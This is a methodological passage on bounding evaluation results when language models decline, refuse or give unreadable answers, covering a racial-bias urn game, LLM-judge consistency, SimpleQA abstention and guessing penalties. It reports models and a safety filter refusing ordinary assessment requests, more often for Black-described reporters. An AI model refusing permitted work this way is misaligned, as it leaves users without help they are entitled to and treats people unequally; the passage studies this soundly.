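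At high effort, Luna assessed 81 of the 150 Black-described reporters and 137 of the 150 white-described ones. If a Black description can only add declines, Luna would also have assessed the reporters in those 81 sessions had the prompt called them white. Apart from chance, 81 of the 137 assessed white-described sessions are therefore ones that Luna would have assessed under either description. The analyst drops the other 56, or 41%, in two separate calculations, one removing the sessions with the lowest stated reliabilities and the other removing those with the highest.

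Arnold and colleagues report bounds of 0.010 to 0.092 on the difference in trust. Since the Black-described average is 0.85, the white-described average must be about 0.84 after dropping the lowest values and 0.76 after dropping the highest. At low effort, the two decline rates are closer, the trimming share is about 24%, and the bounds are 0.004 to 0.054. Both ranges lie entirely above zero, so under the assumption, selective declining can't account for all of the extra trust. It could account for most of the difference, or it could make the difference look smaller than it is.

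The upper bound of 0.092 is slightly too high for this reconstruction. Dropping the lowest 56 values raises the white-described average by 0.031, so those 56 must average about 0.045 below the full group. The lowest 81 values consist of those 56 plus 25 that are at least as high, so their average can't be lower than that of the 56. This limits the upper bound to about 0.086, or 0.089 after allowing for rounding in the published figures.

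It is unclear from the methods section which sessions Arnold and colleagues used. Their regressions exclude descriptions that consist of a single race word. In the remaining sessions the extra trust is larger, at 0.052, which would allow an upper bound of 0.092. The section also describes trimming "by the difference in decline rates", which is 37 percentage points. Lee instead divides that difference by the share of sessions assessed in the arm being trimmed, which gives 41%. Trimming only 37% of the assessed sessions would also allow an upper bound of 0.092, but the lower bound should then be closer to 0.005 than 0.010.

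Sampling error is a bigger problem for the lower bound. Arnold and colleagues give the bounds without standard errors. About a tenth of Luna's assessments at high effort were full trust (a reliability of 1), which alone implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.06. The difference between two averages of 81 such values would have a standard error of about 0.009, almost as large as the lower bound. The trimming share adds error too, because it is uncertain by nearly five percentage points. A confidence interval that allowed for both sources of error would probably include zero.

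Arnold and colleagues also point to Opus, which assessed the reporter in all 1,320 of its sessions, so its results need no trimming. Opus still gave Black-described reporters more trust. The difference at low effort, 0.020 in their regression, is more than six times its standard error, which is strong evidence of this tendency in Opus. That makes a similar tendency in Luna more plausible, but Luna comes from a different developer and declines far more often.

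### Whether a Black description only adds declines

Arnold and colleagues assume that "a Black description never makes a decline less likely". Luna's decline rates at high effort fit this assumption well, since Luna declined every Black description that included a gender and status more often than every white one.

Terra's rates differ in the opposite direction. At low effort, it declined to assess white-described reporters 12 points more often, a difference of about two standard errors. This weakens the general argument for the assumption, which is that training teaches models to avoid judging people by protected traits and that "Black" triggers this avoidance more than "white" does. It doesn't refute the assumption for Luna, because each model's bounds depend only on that model's behaviour. But if models from the same developer can differ in this way, an analyst needs evidence about each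 one separately.

There is a further difficulty, which the Job Corps data didn't raise so sharply. A language model's output is partly random, so it can decline a reporter on one run and assess the same reporter on the next. A statement about how *likely* a decline is therefore doesn't guarantee what trimming requires, which is that no individual session goes the other way. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) considers the case where selection in one arm is independent of selection in the other, once the analyst has taken recorded characteristics into account. All four groups then exist, and one-directional selection fails. With Luna's rates, the 150 sessions would divide like this:

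| Luna would assess the reporter | One-directional selection | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under both descriptions | 81 | 74 |
| Only if white-described | 56 | 63 |
| Only if Black-described | 0 | 7 |
| Under neither | 13 | 6 |

Seven exceptions matter when the lower bound is only 0.010. The analyst would have to drop seven Black-described sessions as well, and if those averaged 0.96 or more in reliability, the lower bound would fall to zero or below. That is quite possible, since a tenth of Luna's assessments were full trust. In Okamoto's version of trimming, the analyst could allow for the exceptions by setting the minimum overlap at about 91%, but would also have to assume that the seven sessions were typical of the 81.

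Trimming would also be unnecessary if the judgements were missing at random, meaning that whether Luna assessed a reporter had nothing to do with the reliability it would have stated. The untrimmed difference of 0.041 would then need no correction.

### What the shared seeds could reveal

Arnold and colleagues used the same random seed for every configuration, so each model faced the same urns, chips and reports. If the tasks also match across descriptions, an analyst could pair the Black-described and white-described sessions that share a task and count the pairs in which Luna assessed only the Black-described reporter. The expected count in 150 pairs is zero if selection is one-directional and about seven if the runs are independent.

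It is unclear whether such pairs exist in the main experiment. Arnold and colleagues describe the evidence as identical across descriptions, but also say they drew the tasks independently of the descriptions. They specify session-by-session matching only for a later experiment with scored answers. Matching might not change much, because across all ten configurations, task features such as the urns' proportions and the reported colour explained only 1.7% of the variation in declining within each description. Two runs with the same task would therefore be nearly independent, and the count would probably be close to seven.

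Those seven pairs still wouldn't show what a single run would have done with a different description. The seed fixes the task but not the model's sampling, the random choice of each token (a word or part of a word) in its reply. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain that reusing a random seed for the sampling is not enough either, because a change in the number of tokens shifts which random number goes with which token. They store the random state behind each token and reuse it after changing the prompt or part of the reply. This requires control over the sampling, which they had because they ran open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, on their own machines.

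Even then, the answer depends on the procedure that turns random numbers into tokens. Chatzi and colleagues note that different procedures can give a model the same probabilities but produce different replies to the altered prompt. They choose one that tends to keep the original token unless the change makes another token relatively more likely. So the number of sessions that Luna would have assessed under both descriptions has no single correct value until someone specifies the procedure. The decline rates alone only narrow it to between 68 and 81.

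Dropping the assumption about direction can make the bounds much wider. Coppock's bounds on the friendliness of replies run from −66 to +65 points, although the response rates differ by less than six points. If he had assumed that no official would answer a Latino sender but ignore a white one, the range would have been at most nine points wide.

He also compared the 719 matched pairs of officials in which both members had replied, and found replies to Latino senders 5.6 points less friendly. This assumes that both officials would have answered either sender, which nobody can verify. With matched sessions, an evaluator could similarly compare Luna's stated reliabilities in the 70 or so pairs where it assessed both reporters. This would give a single estimate with an ordinary confidence interval, but it would rest on a similar assumption.

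### The reporters outside the bounds

Even perfect bounds would show only whether Luna rates Black-described reporters as less reliable when it would assess them under either description. The evidence suggests that it doesn't. But under one-directional selection, Luna uses a white-described reporter's information and ignores the same information from a Black-described one in another 56 of the 150 sessions, and trimming removes exactly those sessions. In the example with 70% red chips, a red report would raise the estimate from 70% to 79% if the reporter were described as white, but leaves it at 70% when the reporter is described as Black.

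The decline rates and the overall difference of −0.094 show this harm without any need for bounds. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 69 declines against 13 only about twice in ten trillion experiments. A small advantage for the Black-described reporters whom Luna does assess does not help those it declines to assess.

Arnold and colleagues tried to reduce the declines, and therefore the missing data. But when they warned Luna at low effort that reports are not always accurate, it declined to assess 72% of Black-described reporters, up from 34%, and 37% of white-described ones, up from 13%. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant led it to decline between 63% and 93% of reporters in every group, including those with no description.

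A twelve-round version of the game worked better. Each model assessed the same reporter throughout, and the researchers scored each stated reliability as a forecast and revealed after every round whether the report had been true. Luna declined to assess nearly every reporter at first, but its average stated reliability rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as the record grew, with no clear difference between Black-described and white-described reporters. In four of the five configurations that played this version, the racial gap was below 0.02 by the last rounds. These results don't fill in the missing judgements from the original game, because assessing a reporter with a known record is a different task. They do suggest that evidence about a person, where available, can replace the model's starting assumption.

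### Requests refused before the model answered

Fable 5.1 is missing from the comparison above because a safety filter refused 54% of its sessions before the model produced an answer. The model declined by stating 0.5 in another 27% of sessions and gave unreadable responses in 11%. Only about 8% contained an assessment. The filter refused 66% of sessions in which the reporter was described as Black and 41% of those in which the reporter was described as white.

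Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, says that a separate classifier can stop a request before any output and that the response usually includes the policy area. Arnold and colleagues don't break the refusals down by area. One area covers attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a common trigger is a prompt that asks for a reasoning field in structured output. The urn game requires a justification in structured output, so its format may have contributed to the refusals, although Anthropic says that developers can still ask for short explanations. But the format is the same for every description, so it can't by itself explain a 25-point racial difference.

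Trimming is of little use here. An assessment rate of 8% would leave about a dozen assessed sessions on each side, and without an assumption about direction, there might be no always-assessed sessions. The refusals depended on the prompt. In a follow-up, the filter refused 23% of reporters described as Black and 7% of those described as white in the version without scoring. When Arnold and colleagues added the scoring rule to the prompt, the filter refused none of 120 first rounds.

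## Language-model judges that decline items: worst-case ranges and paired comparisons

Developers often use one language model to grade another model's output. The grading model, called a judge, reads a text or a pair of texts and returns a label such as "yes", "4" or "A". Like any other model, a judge can decline to answer, and the item then has no verdict.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often judges change their verdict when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Their benchmark has 880 items: 250 statements to mark as correct or not, 250 summaries to rate for coherence from 1 to 5, 250 pairs of passages in which the judge picks the one more relevant to a query, and 130 pairs of responses in which it picks the better one. They gave each item to 25 judges under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following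 statement accurate?". They also repeated the wordings unchanged, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

Each pair presents one item under two wordings, and a judge's score is the share of pairs on which it gives the same verdict both times. The score ignores whether the verdicts are right, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way gets 100%. The drop due to rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on exact repeats minus this score. On average, the drop was 18 percentage points for coherence, 6 for factual statements, 4.5 for comparing responses and 3 for relevance.

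### A judge that declined a quarter of the relevance items

The relevance passages are medical texts about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the requests to judge them, and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 22 judges from other developers declined none. Each item appeared in two passage orders and two wordings, for a total of 1,000 requests to Sonnet. Sonnet returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the researchers' software could not read.

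Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement, since the judge completed an answer. They leave out any pair with a refusal, since a judge that gave no verdict has not contradicted itself. They reject treating refusal as a third label, because a judge that refused everything would then score 100%.

Leaving out refusals is also a problem, because a change of wording can affect whether the judge answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report worst-case bounds of 48.6% and 74.6% for Sonnet's agreement. The bounds are 26 percentage points apart because refusals affected 130 of the 500 pairs.

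These bounds imply that Sonnet agreed with itself on 243 of the other 370 pairs, or 65.7%. But the main results give 58.4%, which would be 216 of 370 and would put the bounds at 43.2% and 69.2%. Perhaps both replies were unreadable in 27 pairs, and only one of the calculations counted those pairs as matching.

Under either version, the bounds are narrow enough to compare Sonnet with Haiku. Haiku refused nothing, and its judgments matched on 93.0% of pairs, well above Sonnet's highest possible rate. But much of this gap comes from formatting. When Sonnet did not refuse, 33% of its replies were unreadable under one wording and 12% under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's relevance result is not evidence about sensitivity to wording.

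The comparison between Haiku and Opus is less certain. Opus looks more consistent, at 96.4%, but its refusals affected at least 26 pairs. If it had contradicted itself on all of them, its consistency rate would be about 91%, below Haiku's. A 5% refusal rate is therefore enough to make this ranking uncertain, although Sonnet, with a 25% refusal rate, is still clearly behind.

### How much the missing results matter

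Many benchmarks lose only a few results, so the worst-case range over all items is narrow. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) tested whether models can recognise an object from its outline when the outline is a clear patch in a fogged mirror that shows an unrelated scene. They counted invalid answers as wrong and technical failures as missing. Of 500 images that they also showed to people, 498 had complete results from both GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Luna recognised 51.6% of the 498 objects and Gemini 79.3%. The worst-case ranges for all 500 are about 51.4–51.8% for Luna and 79.0–79.4% for Gemini. People scored about 70%, so the two missing images could not change the order of the three.

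In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) asked models to recommend five apartments from a list of 120 New York listings. Lo counted a recommendation as poor if another apartment on the list was at least as good on rent, commute and number of bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. Across the main study, 209 of 6,840 calls (3.1%) returned nothing usable. For GPT-5.6 Luna with a plain prompt, 57 of 1,800 calls failed, and 39.0% of the recommendations in the rest were poor. Counting the missing recommendations as either all acceptable or all poor gives a worst-case range of 37.8% to 41.0%.

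| Evaluation | Unscored share | Rate on scored results | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadaei and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | 0.4% | 51.6% | 51.4–51.8% |
| Lo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2% | 39.0% | 37.8–41.0% |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 65.7% | 48.6–74.6% |

A small unscored share can still matter if the effect being measured is small. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts influence its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for use, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The history changed the models' answers by about five percentage points on average, a standardised effect (the average change divided by its standard deviation) of −0.17. Under Temkit's formula, a negative value means a move away from the verdict the history favoured, although Temkit describes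 the effect in the text as a pull towards it.

About 7% of the replies were unreadable. When Temkit filled them in with the answers that would most weaken the effect, the effect shrank to −0.025, and with the answers that would most strengthen it, it grew to −0.32. The true effect could therefore be almost twice as large as reported or nearly zero. Most of the unreadable replies came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results for those two models are less certain than the average.

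Lo also tested whether the advice changed with the renter's name or with a mention of a housing voucher. The failed calls were unevenly spread, with Luna failing on 4.7% of calls without a name and 2.4% of calls with names that people tend to associate with Black Americans. Lo found no clear difference in the advice, then bounded each comparison. For those names, compared with no name, the difference in the share of poor recommendations could be anywhere from −5 to +4 points. The difference in how far the recommended rents exceeded the best available ones could be anywhere from −$120 to +$140 a month.

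The ranges show that any difference in this sample is at most 5 points or $140 a month. Lo argues that the finding of no difference is also safe because every range includes zero, but the same ranges include real differences that the failed calls could be masking.

### Counting the always-answered items

Lee had to trim the Job Corps wage data because he couldn't tell which workers were always employed. Evaluators with item-by-item records can instead count the items that were always answered.

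Suppose the records for models A and B turn out like this:

| Items | Number | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answered | 55 | 45 | 44 |
| Only A answered | 35 | 18 | unknown |
| Only B answered | 5 | unknown | 4 |
| Neither answered | 5 | unknown | unknown |

The totals are the same as before, 63 right out of 90 for A and 48 out of 60 for B. But we can now identify the items that both answered, and B got one fewer of them right than A, a difference of about 2 points. With only the totals, trimming gave a range for B minus A of −20 to +25 points if A answered everything that B answered, and −24 to +50 without that assumption.

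Pairing also reduces sampling error. Suppose that on the 55 shared items both models were right 40 times, only A was right 5 times, only B was right 4 times and both were wrong 6 times. The 46 items where both models had the same result don't affect the difference. Its standard error is about √(5 + 4)/55, or 5.5 points. If the models had answered separate samples of 55 items with the same success rates, the standard error would have been about 7.5 points.

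The records don't narrow the range for the full set, though, because they show which results are missing but not what those results would have been. On the 35 items that only A answered, B could be anywhere from 18 behind to 17 ahead. On the five that only B answered, it could be from 1 behind to 4 ahead, and on the five that neither answered, from 5 behind to 5 ahead. Adding these to the one-item deficit on the shared items gives a range of −25 to +25 points, the same range that the totals gave.

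A comparison on shared items can be exact for those items, but it doesn't show how the judges would compare on the rest. Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated their relevance estimates for the three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that every judge had answered under both wordings. The estimates changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that answering different items did not cause the differences between the judges. The recalculation excludes the other 63 items, which may be the most sensitive medical questions.

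Adding models to a comparison can shrink but never enlarge the set of items that every model answered, and one model can remove an item for all the others. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. One item was "Tell the truth", which respondents rate by how well it describes them. Gemma 4 31B responded to 478 of 512 requests to rate it by asking for a phrase to rate, apparently because it took the item as an instruction. Limiting the comparison to questions that all nine models answered would lose nearly all the data for this item. Chidichimo and colleagues instead leave Gemma's result for that part of the questionnaire blank.

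### Answers that vary from run to run

The table for A and B treats "answered" as a fixed property of an item, but whether an item is answered can change from run to run. Judges' verdicts can also change, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model choose its most likely words. On exact repeats in the *JudgeSense* experiment, agreement ranged from 63% to 100% across judges and tasks. Agreement also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Haiku's coherence ratings matched on 99.8% of repeats through a direct connection, but on only 68.4% when an agent program sent the items in batches of fifty.

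Sonnet's refusals were much more stable than this. It made 249 refusals across 130 pairs, so it must have refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one in 11. If each request had independently had a 25% chance of refusal, about 31 pairs would have had two refusals and 187 would have had one. Whether Sonnet refused therefore depended almost entirely on the item, and a single run under each wording is a fairly good guide to which items it will answer. In the urn experiment, by contrast, features of the task explained very little of whether models declined.

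When answering varies between runs, each item has a probability of being answered, which repeated runs can estimate, and belongs to the always-answered group only to a degree. An item that a model answers 90% of the time has about a 59% chance of being answered on all five of five runs, compared with about 3% for an item it answers half the time. Five runs can therefore separate most borderline items from reliable ones, though some reliable items will go unanswered at least once by chance.

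The evaluator then needs a rule for borderline items. They can keep only items that both models answer on at least nine of ten runs, or weight each item by the product of the two answer rates. For example, an item that A answers 80% of the time and B answers 50% of the time gets a weight of 0.4. If the runs are independent, this weighting matches the average comparison from one run of each model.

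Weighting uses more of the data but brings back some of the original problem. A model may answer a borderline item only on runs when its reasoning went well, and its success rate on those runs would then be higher than it could achieve on the others. A strict cut-off mostly avoids this, but the result describes fewer items.

The number of repeats should depend on their purpose. Temkit ran each condition ten times because, in a pilot, the judges' answers agreed with the majority verdict 95.9% of the time. Ten runs are enough to estimate an average shift over many items, but they leave a wide margin of error around any one item's answer rate. Repeats also can't recover a verdict on an item that the model refuses every time.

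### Bounding the full set in a paired design

Chidichimo and colleagues used worst-case bounds to check 270 paired comparisons. Their benchmark tests whether language models can stand in for human survey respondents. In one part, nine models predicted how 430 real people had answered 14 questions each, using different descriptions of the same person. The simplest description gave only demographic facts. Others added the person's earlier survey answers, their own account of themselves or a structured summary of that account. The six kinds of description make 15 pairs, and nine models with two runs each bring the total to 270.

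Each prediction has an error between 0 and 1. The main analysis compares two descriptions only on the questions for which the model gave a valid answer with both. To check whether the missing answers could change the result, Chidichimo and colleagues went back to the full set of questions. For descriptions a and b, they calculated:

lowest difference = average of (lowest possible error with b − highest possible error with a)

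highest difference = average of (highest possible error with b − lowest possible error with a)

If the model gave a valid answer to a question, the lowest and highest possible errors for that question both equal the recorded error. Otherwise, they are 0 and 1. The calculation averages over each person's questions first and then over the 430 people, so each person has equal weight.

In 256 of the 270 comparisons, the two limits were on the same side of zero. For these people and questions, the missing answers could therefore have changed which description gave the smaller average error in only 14 comparisons.

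Chidichimo and colleagues then accounted for chance in who was sampled. They drew 500 new samples from the 430 people, with replacement, and recalculated both limits each time. They took the 2.5th percentile of the lower limits and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ones. These wider ranges excluded zero in only 102 comparisons.

Most of the drop from 256 to 102 comes from sampling error. In the main analysis, which ignores missing answers, the confidence intervals excluded zero in 117 comparisons. Also accounting for missing answers removed only 15 of these. Adding respondents would therefore do more to settle these comparisons than recovering the missing answers.

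Giving Mistral Small the earlier survey answers and the summary raised its average error by 0.015 in the first run. The worst-case limits were 0.008 and 0.019, so the extra information made its predictions worse for these people whatever the missing answers were. The limits are only 0.011 apart because the unscored shares for the two descriptions add up to about 1%. Allowing for sampling error widened the range to between −0.005 and 0.032, which includes zero. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same information reduced the error by 0.047, and the final range, −0.057 to −0.038, still shows an improvement.

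The bounds don't account for a larger gap in the data. Chidichimo and colleagues dropped 82 of their original 512 people because the summaries of their accounts failed an accuracy check. Filling in those people's missing errors with 0 and then 1 would widen the bounds on any comparison between a summary and the demographic facts by about 0.16, several times the largest effect. It is somewhat reassuring that the models' errors for these 82 people under the other descriptions were similar to those for everyone else. A researcher who would use only summaries that pass the check may not need results for these people.

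### Judges that answer but make the same mistakes

Even when judges give a verdict on every item, the truth can remain uncertain because the judges may be wrong. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider what can be learned from judges' labels about the true share of items with some property, such as comments that are toxic. They allow the judges' errors to be related in any way, since language models share much of their training data and many training methods. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Guneet Kohli that the votes of nine leading judges contained only about as much independent information as two.

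Without some outside check on the judges' accuracy, the true share of toxic comments could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the labels could be unrelated to the truth. Unanimous verdicts don't narrow this range, because all the judges could be making the same mistake. Assuming that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" labels as other comments doesn't narrow it either, because the two kinds could still get equally many.

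The range narrows if researchers have tested a judge on items with known answers. Suppose the judge labels at least a share a of toxic comments as toxic, and at least a share b of harmless comments as harmless. Let w be the share of all comments that it labels toxic. Chen and colleagues show that:

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ true share ≤ w/a

The upper limit holds because the judge catches at least a share a of the toxic comments, so w is at least a times the true share. For the lower limit, w is largest for a given true share when the judge catches every toxic comment and wrongly flags a share 1 − b of the harmless ones. If a judge labels 30% of comments toxic, and a is 80% and b is 90%, the true share is between 22% and 37.5%. These limits are sharp for yes-or-no labels. For graded scores, the full distribution of scores can narrow them.

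Researchers who use several judges should also record which judge gave each label. Two votes out of four mean more if they come from the two most reliable judges, and a simple count loses that information. In a study of toxic comments with three named models, Chen and colleagues found that using each model's own accuracy made the range about half as wide as counting votes did.

Refusals add to this uncertainty. Suppose the same judge labels 900 of 1,000 comments and declines the other 100. If it labels 30% of the 900 as toxic, and the accuracy limits hold for the comments it labels, then between 200 and 337.5 of the 900 are toxic. Between 0 and 100 of the declined comments could also be toxic, so the true share for the whole set is between 20% and about 44%. Of that 24-percentage-point range, about 14 points come from the judge's possible errors and 10 from the declined comments.

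## Factual questions on which models abstain

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each have one right answer. Of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong, and abstained on 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong, and abstained on one. The comparison gives only these totals, which are enough to calculate several summaries:

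| Summary | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 22% | 24% | −2 points |
| Answered-only rate | 46% | 24% | +22 points |
| Worst-case bounds on the full-set rate | 22–74% | 24–25% | −3 to +50 points |
| Trimming bounds on the rate for always-answered questions | 46% | 0–50% | −4 to +46 points |

The models rank in opposite orders in the first two rows. The two kinds of bounds allow either model to be ahead, but o4-mini could lead only narrowly.

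Reasoning models don't all abstain this often. When OpenAI launched the test, its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, skipped more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that this is because reasoning helps a model recognise when it doesn't know the answer. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, skipped almost no questions, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

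### What trimming requires here

Trimming assumes that o4-mini answered every question that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered. For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 99 and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48, so the analyst drops 51 of o4-mini's results. O4-mini's accuracy on the remaining 48 is 50% (24 right) if all 51 dropped answers were wrong, and 0% if the analyst drops all 24 right answers and 27 wrong ones.

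The result barely depends on this assumption, because o4-mini skipped only one question in 100. Without the assumption, there are still at least 47 questions that both models answered, and the range widens only to between −6 and +47 points. The comparison also requires that both models received the same questions under the same conditions.

The lower limit is just below zero because gpt-5-thinking-mini has two fewer right answers than o4-mini. If three of gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26 wrong answers had been right, it would certainly be ahead on the shared questions. Since OpenAI rounds its figures to whole percentages, the true lower limit could be from about −2 to −6 points.

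Item-by-item records would show how many of o4-mini's 24 right answers were on the 48 shared questions. The totals allow any of these splits:

| o4-mini right on the 48 shared questions | o4-mini right on its other 51 | gpt-5-thinking-mini's lead on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | −4 points |
| 20 | 4 | +4 points |
| 12 | 12 | +21 points |
| 0 | 24 | +46 points |

The last row is very unlikely, since o4-mini would have to fail every question that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered. If those questions were at least as easy for o4-mini as the rest, its success rate on them is 24% or more, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's lead is between −4 and +22 points. With the records, an evaluator could replace this range with a paired comparison and see how well o4-mini did on the questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini skipped.

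### Assuming that answered questions are easier

The bounds on the full-set rate narrow under a similar assumption, that gpt-5-thinking-mini is at least as accurate on the questions it answers as it would be on those it skips. Its success rate on the skipped questions would then be at most 46%, which puts its full-set rate between 22% and 46%. This range is about half as wide as the 22% to 74% range without the assumption.

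The range still includes o4-mini's rate, but only near the bottom. Since o4-mini can't score above 25%, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have the higher full-set rate if it got more than three of its 52 skipped questions (about 6%) right. Blind guessing wouldn't be enough on many of these questions, since a random guess at someone's birthday, for instance, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But models often have partial knowledge of the questions they skip. The system built on Qwen3-8B, from the first section, got 11% right when it had to answer the questions it had skipped. At that rate, gpt-5-thinking-mini would get about 28% of the full set right.

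The assumption is plausible when a model abstains because it is unsure and its confidence is at least a rough guide to its accuracy. It could fail if the test contains many questions about popular misconceptions, because a model may repeat those misconceptions confidently while skipping questions it would have got right.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, give its best answer to each question. A filter then decided whether to show the answer or replace it with "I don't know", so the researchers could grade even the answers that the filter withheld. Their simplest filter uses the probability that the model assigns to its answer being true. A second filter uses 500 questions with known answers to correct those probabilities, which were much too high.

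The correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so the stricter filter shows a subset of what the lenient one shows, and the accuracy of the extra answers can be calculated from the published totals. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 77% of the answers that passed the stricter filter at a 65% confidence threshold were right, compared with about 48% of the extra answers that only the lenient filter showed. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the figures were 37% and about 24%. The difference was much smaller there, and the model's confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right.

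### Making a model answer

A more direct test is to ask the skipped questions again and tell the model to guess. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *JMed48k* with questions from Japanese licensing exams for doctors, nurses and nine other healthcare professions. They had removed the images from 2,579 questions to see how much the models relied on them. GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of these questions and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%, usually because the image was missing.

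Xun and colleagues gave the models 746 of these questions again and told them to choose an answer even without the image. The models answered all but 21. GPT-5 got 25.0% of its answers right and GPT-5 mini got 24.5%, while random guessing would get about 20%. On the questions they had answered without this instruction, they got about 64% and 62% right. Those questions were therefore much easier for them, as the assumption requires.

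The forced guesses also affect the main result, which is how many points of accuracy each model loses without the images:

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Leave out | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Fill in at the forced-guess rate | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Count as right | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |

The first and last rows are worst-case bounds. GPT-5 mini appears to rely on images slightly more than GPT-5 does if refusals count as wrong, but relies on them less when the forced guesses are filled in. Of the three methods that Xun and colleagues used, the one in the third row gives the best estimate, because it uses the models' own answers to the questions they had declined.

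The two GPT-5 models had a success rate of about 25% on skipped questions, compared with 11% for the Qwen3-8B system and roughly 66% in Ling and colleagues' experiment. Much of this difference comes from the question format. A guess has a 50% chance of being right on a true-or-false question and about a 20% chance on these exam questions, but almost no chance when the model has to produce a name or date.

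An instruction to guess may also change how a model answers. To check, an evaluator can give the same instruction with some questions that the model has already answered without it. If accuracy on those questions stays the same, the instruction probably has little effect on how the model answers.

### Scoring rules and the incentive to guess

In their main results, Xun and colleagues count every non-answer as wrong, including refusals, unreadable responses and technical errors. One of their reasons is that a licensing exam tests whether answers are correct, and a candidate who leaves a question blank hasn't given a correct answer.

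Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's page, because it rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

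Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so a model should answer only if it is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

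Applied to the SimpleQA totals, the rules give these scores per 100 questions:

| Scoring rule | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| Threshold 90%, penalty 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking and puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a one-point penalty, however, it scores slightly below a model that abstains on every question, because its answered-only rate of 46% is below the 50% threshold for scoring above zero. The table's penalties were applied after the models had answered, and both might have abstained more if the questions had stated the penalties.

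The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which differs between users. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluators can't match the penalty to every use. They argue that a stated threshold is fair even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because every model can adjust to it. An evaluator can test several thresholds and check whether a model answers fewer questions, and makes fewer errors, as the threshold rises.

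The answered-only rate rewards too much caution, which is the opposite of plain accuracy's fault. A model that answers one question in 100 and gets it right scores 100%.

Kalai and colleagues prove their argument about scoring mathematically, but their further claim, that such scoring is a main reason models still make things up after training, is harder to establish. A list of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy was two points lower than o4-mini's.

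### Knowledge and good abstention

A score can change a great deal without any change in what a model knows. Terven and colleagues compared their filters on the same answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, so any difference comes from the decision to show or withhold an answer. Their third filter, the learned selector, is a copy of the model that they trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict which ones were right. The figures are averages over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%:

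| Filter | Questions answered | Right answers over all questions | Answered-only rate | Penalty score per 100 questions | Worst-case bounds on the full-set rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected confidence | 71% | 46% | 64% | −7.5 | 46–75% |
| Corrected confidence | 20% | 16% | 77% | +2.4 | 16–95% |
| Learned selector | 31% | 26% | 86% | +4.2 | 26–96% |

(The penalty score is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.)

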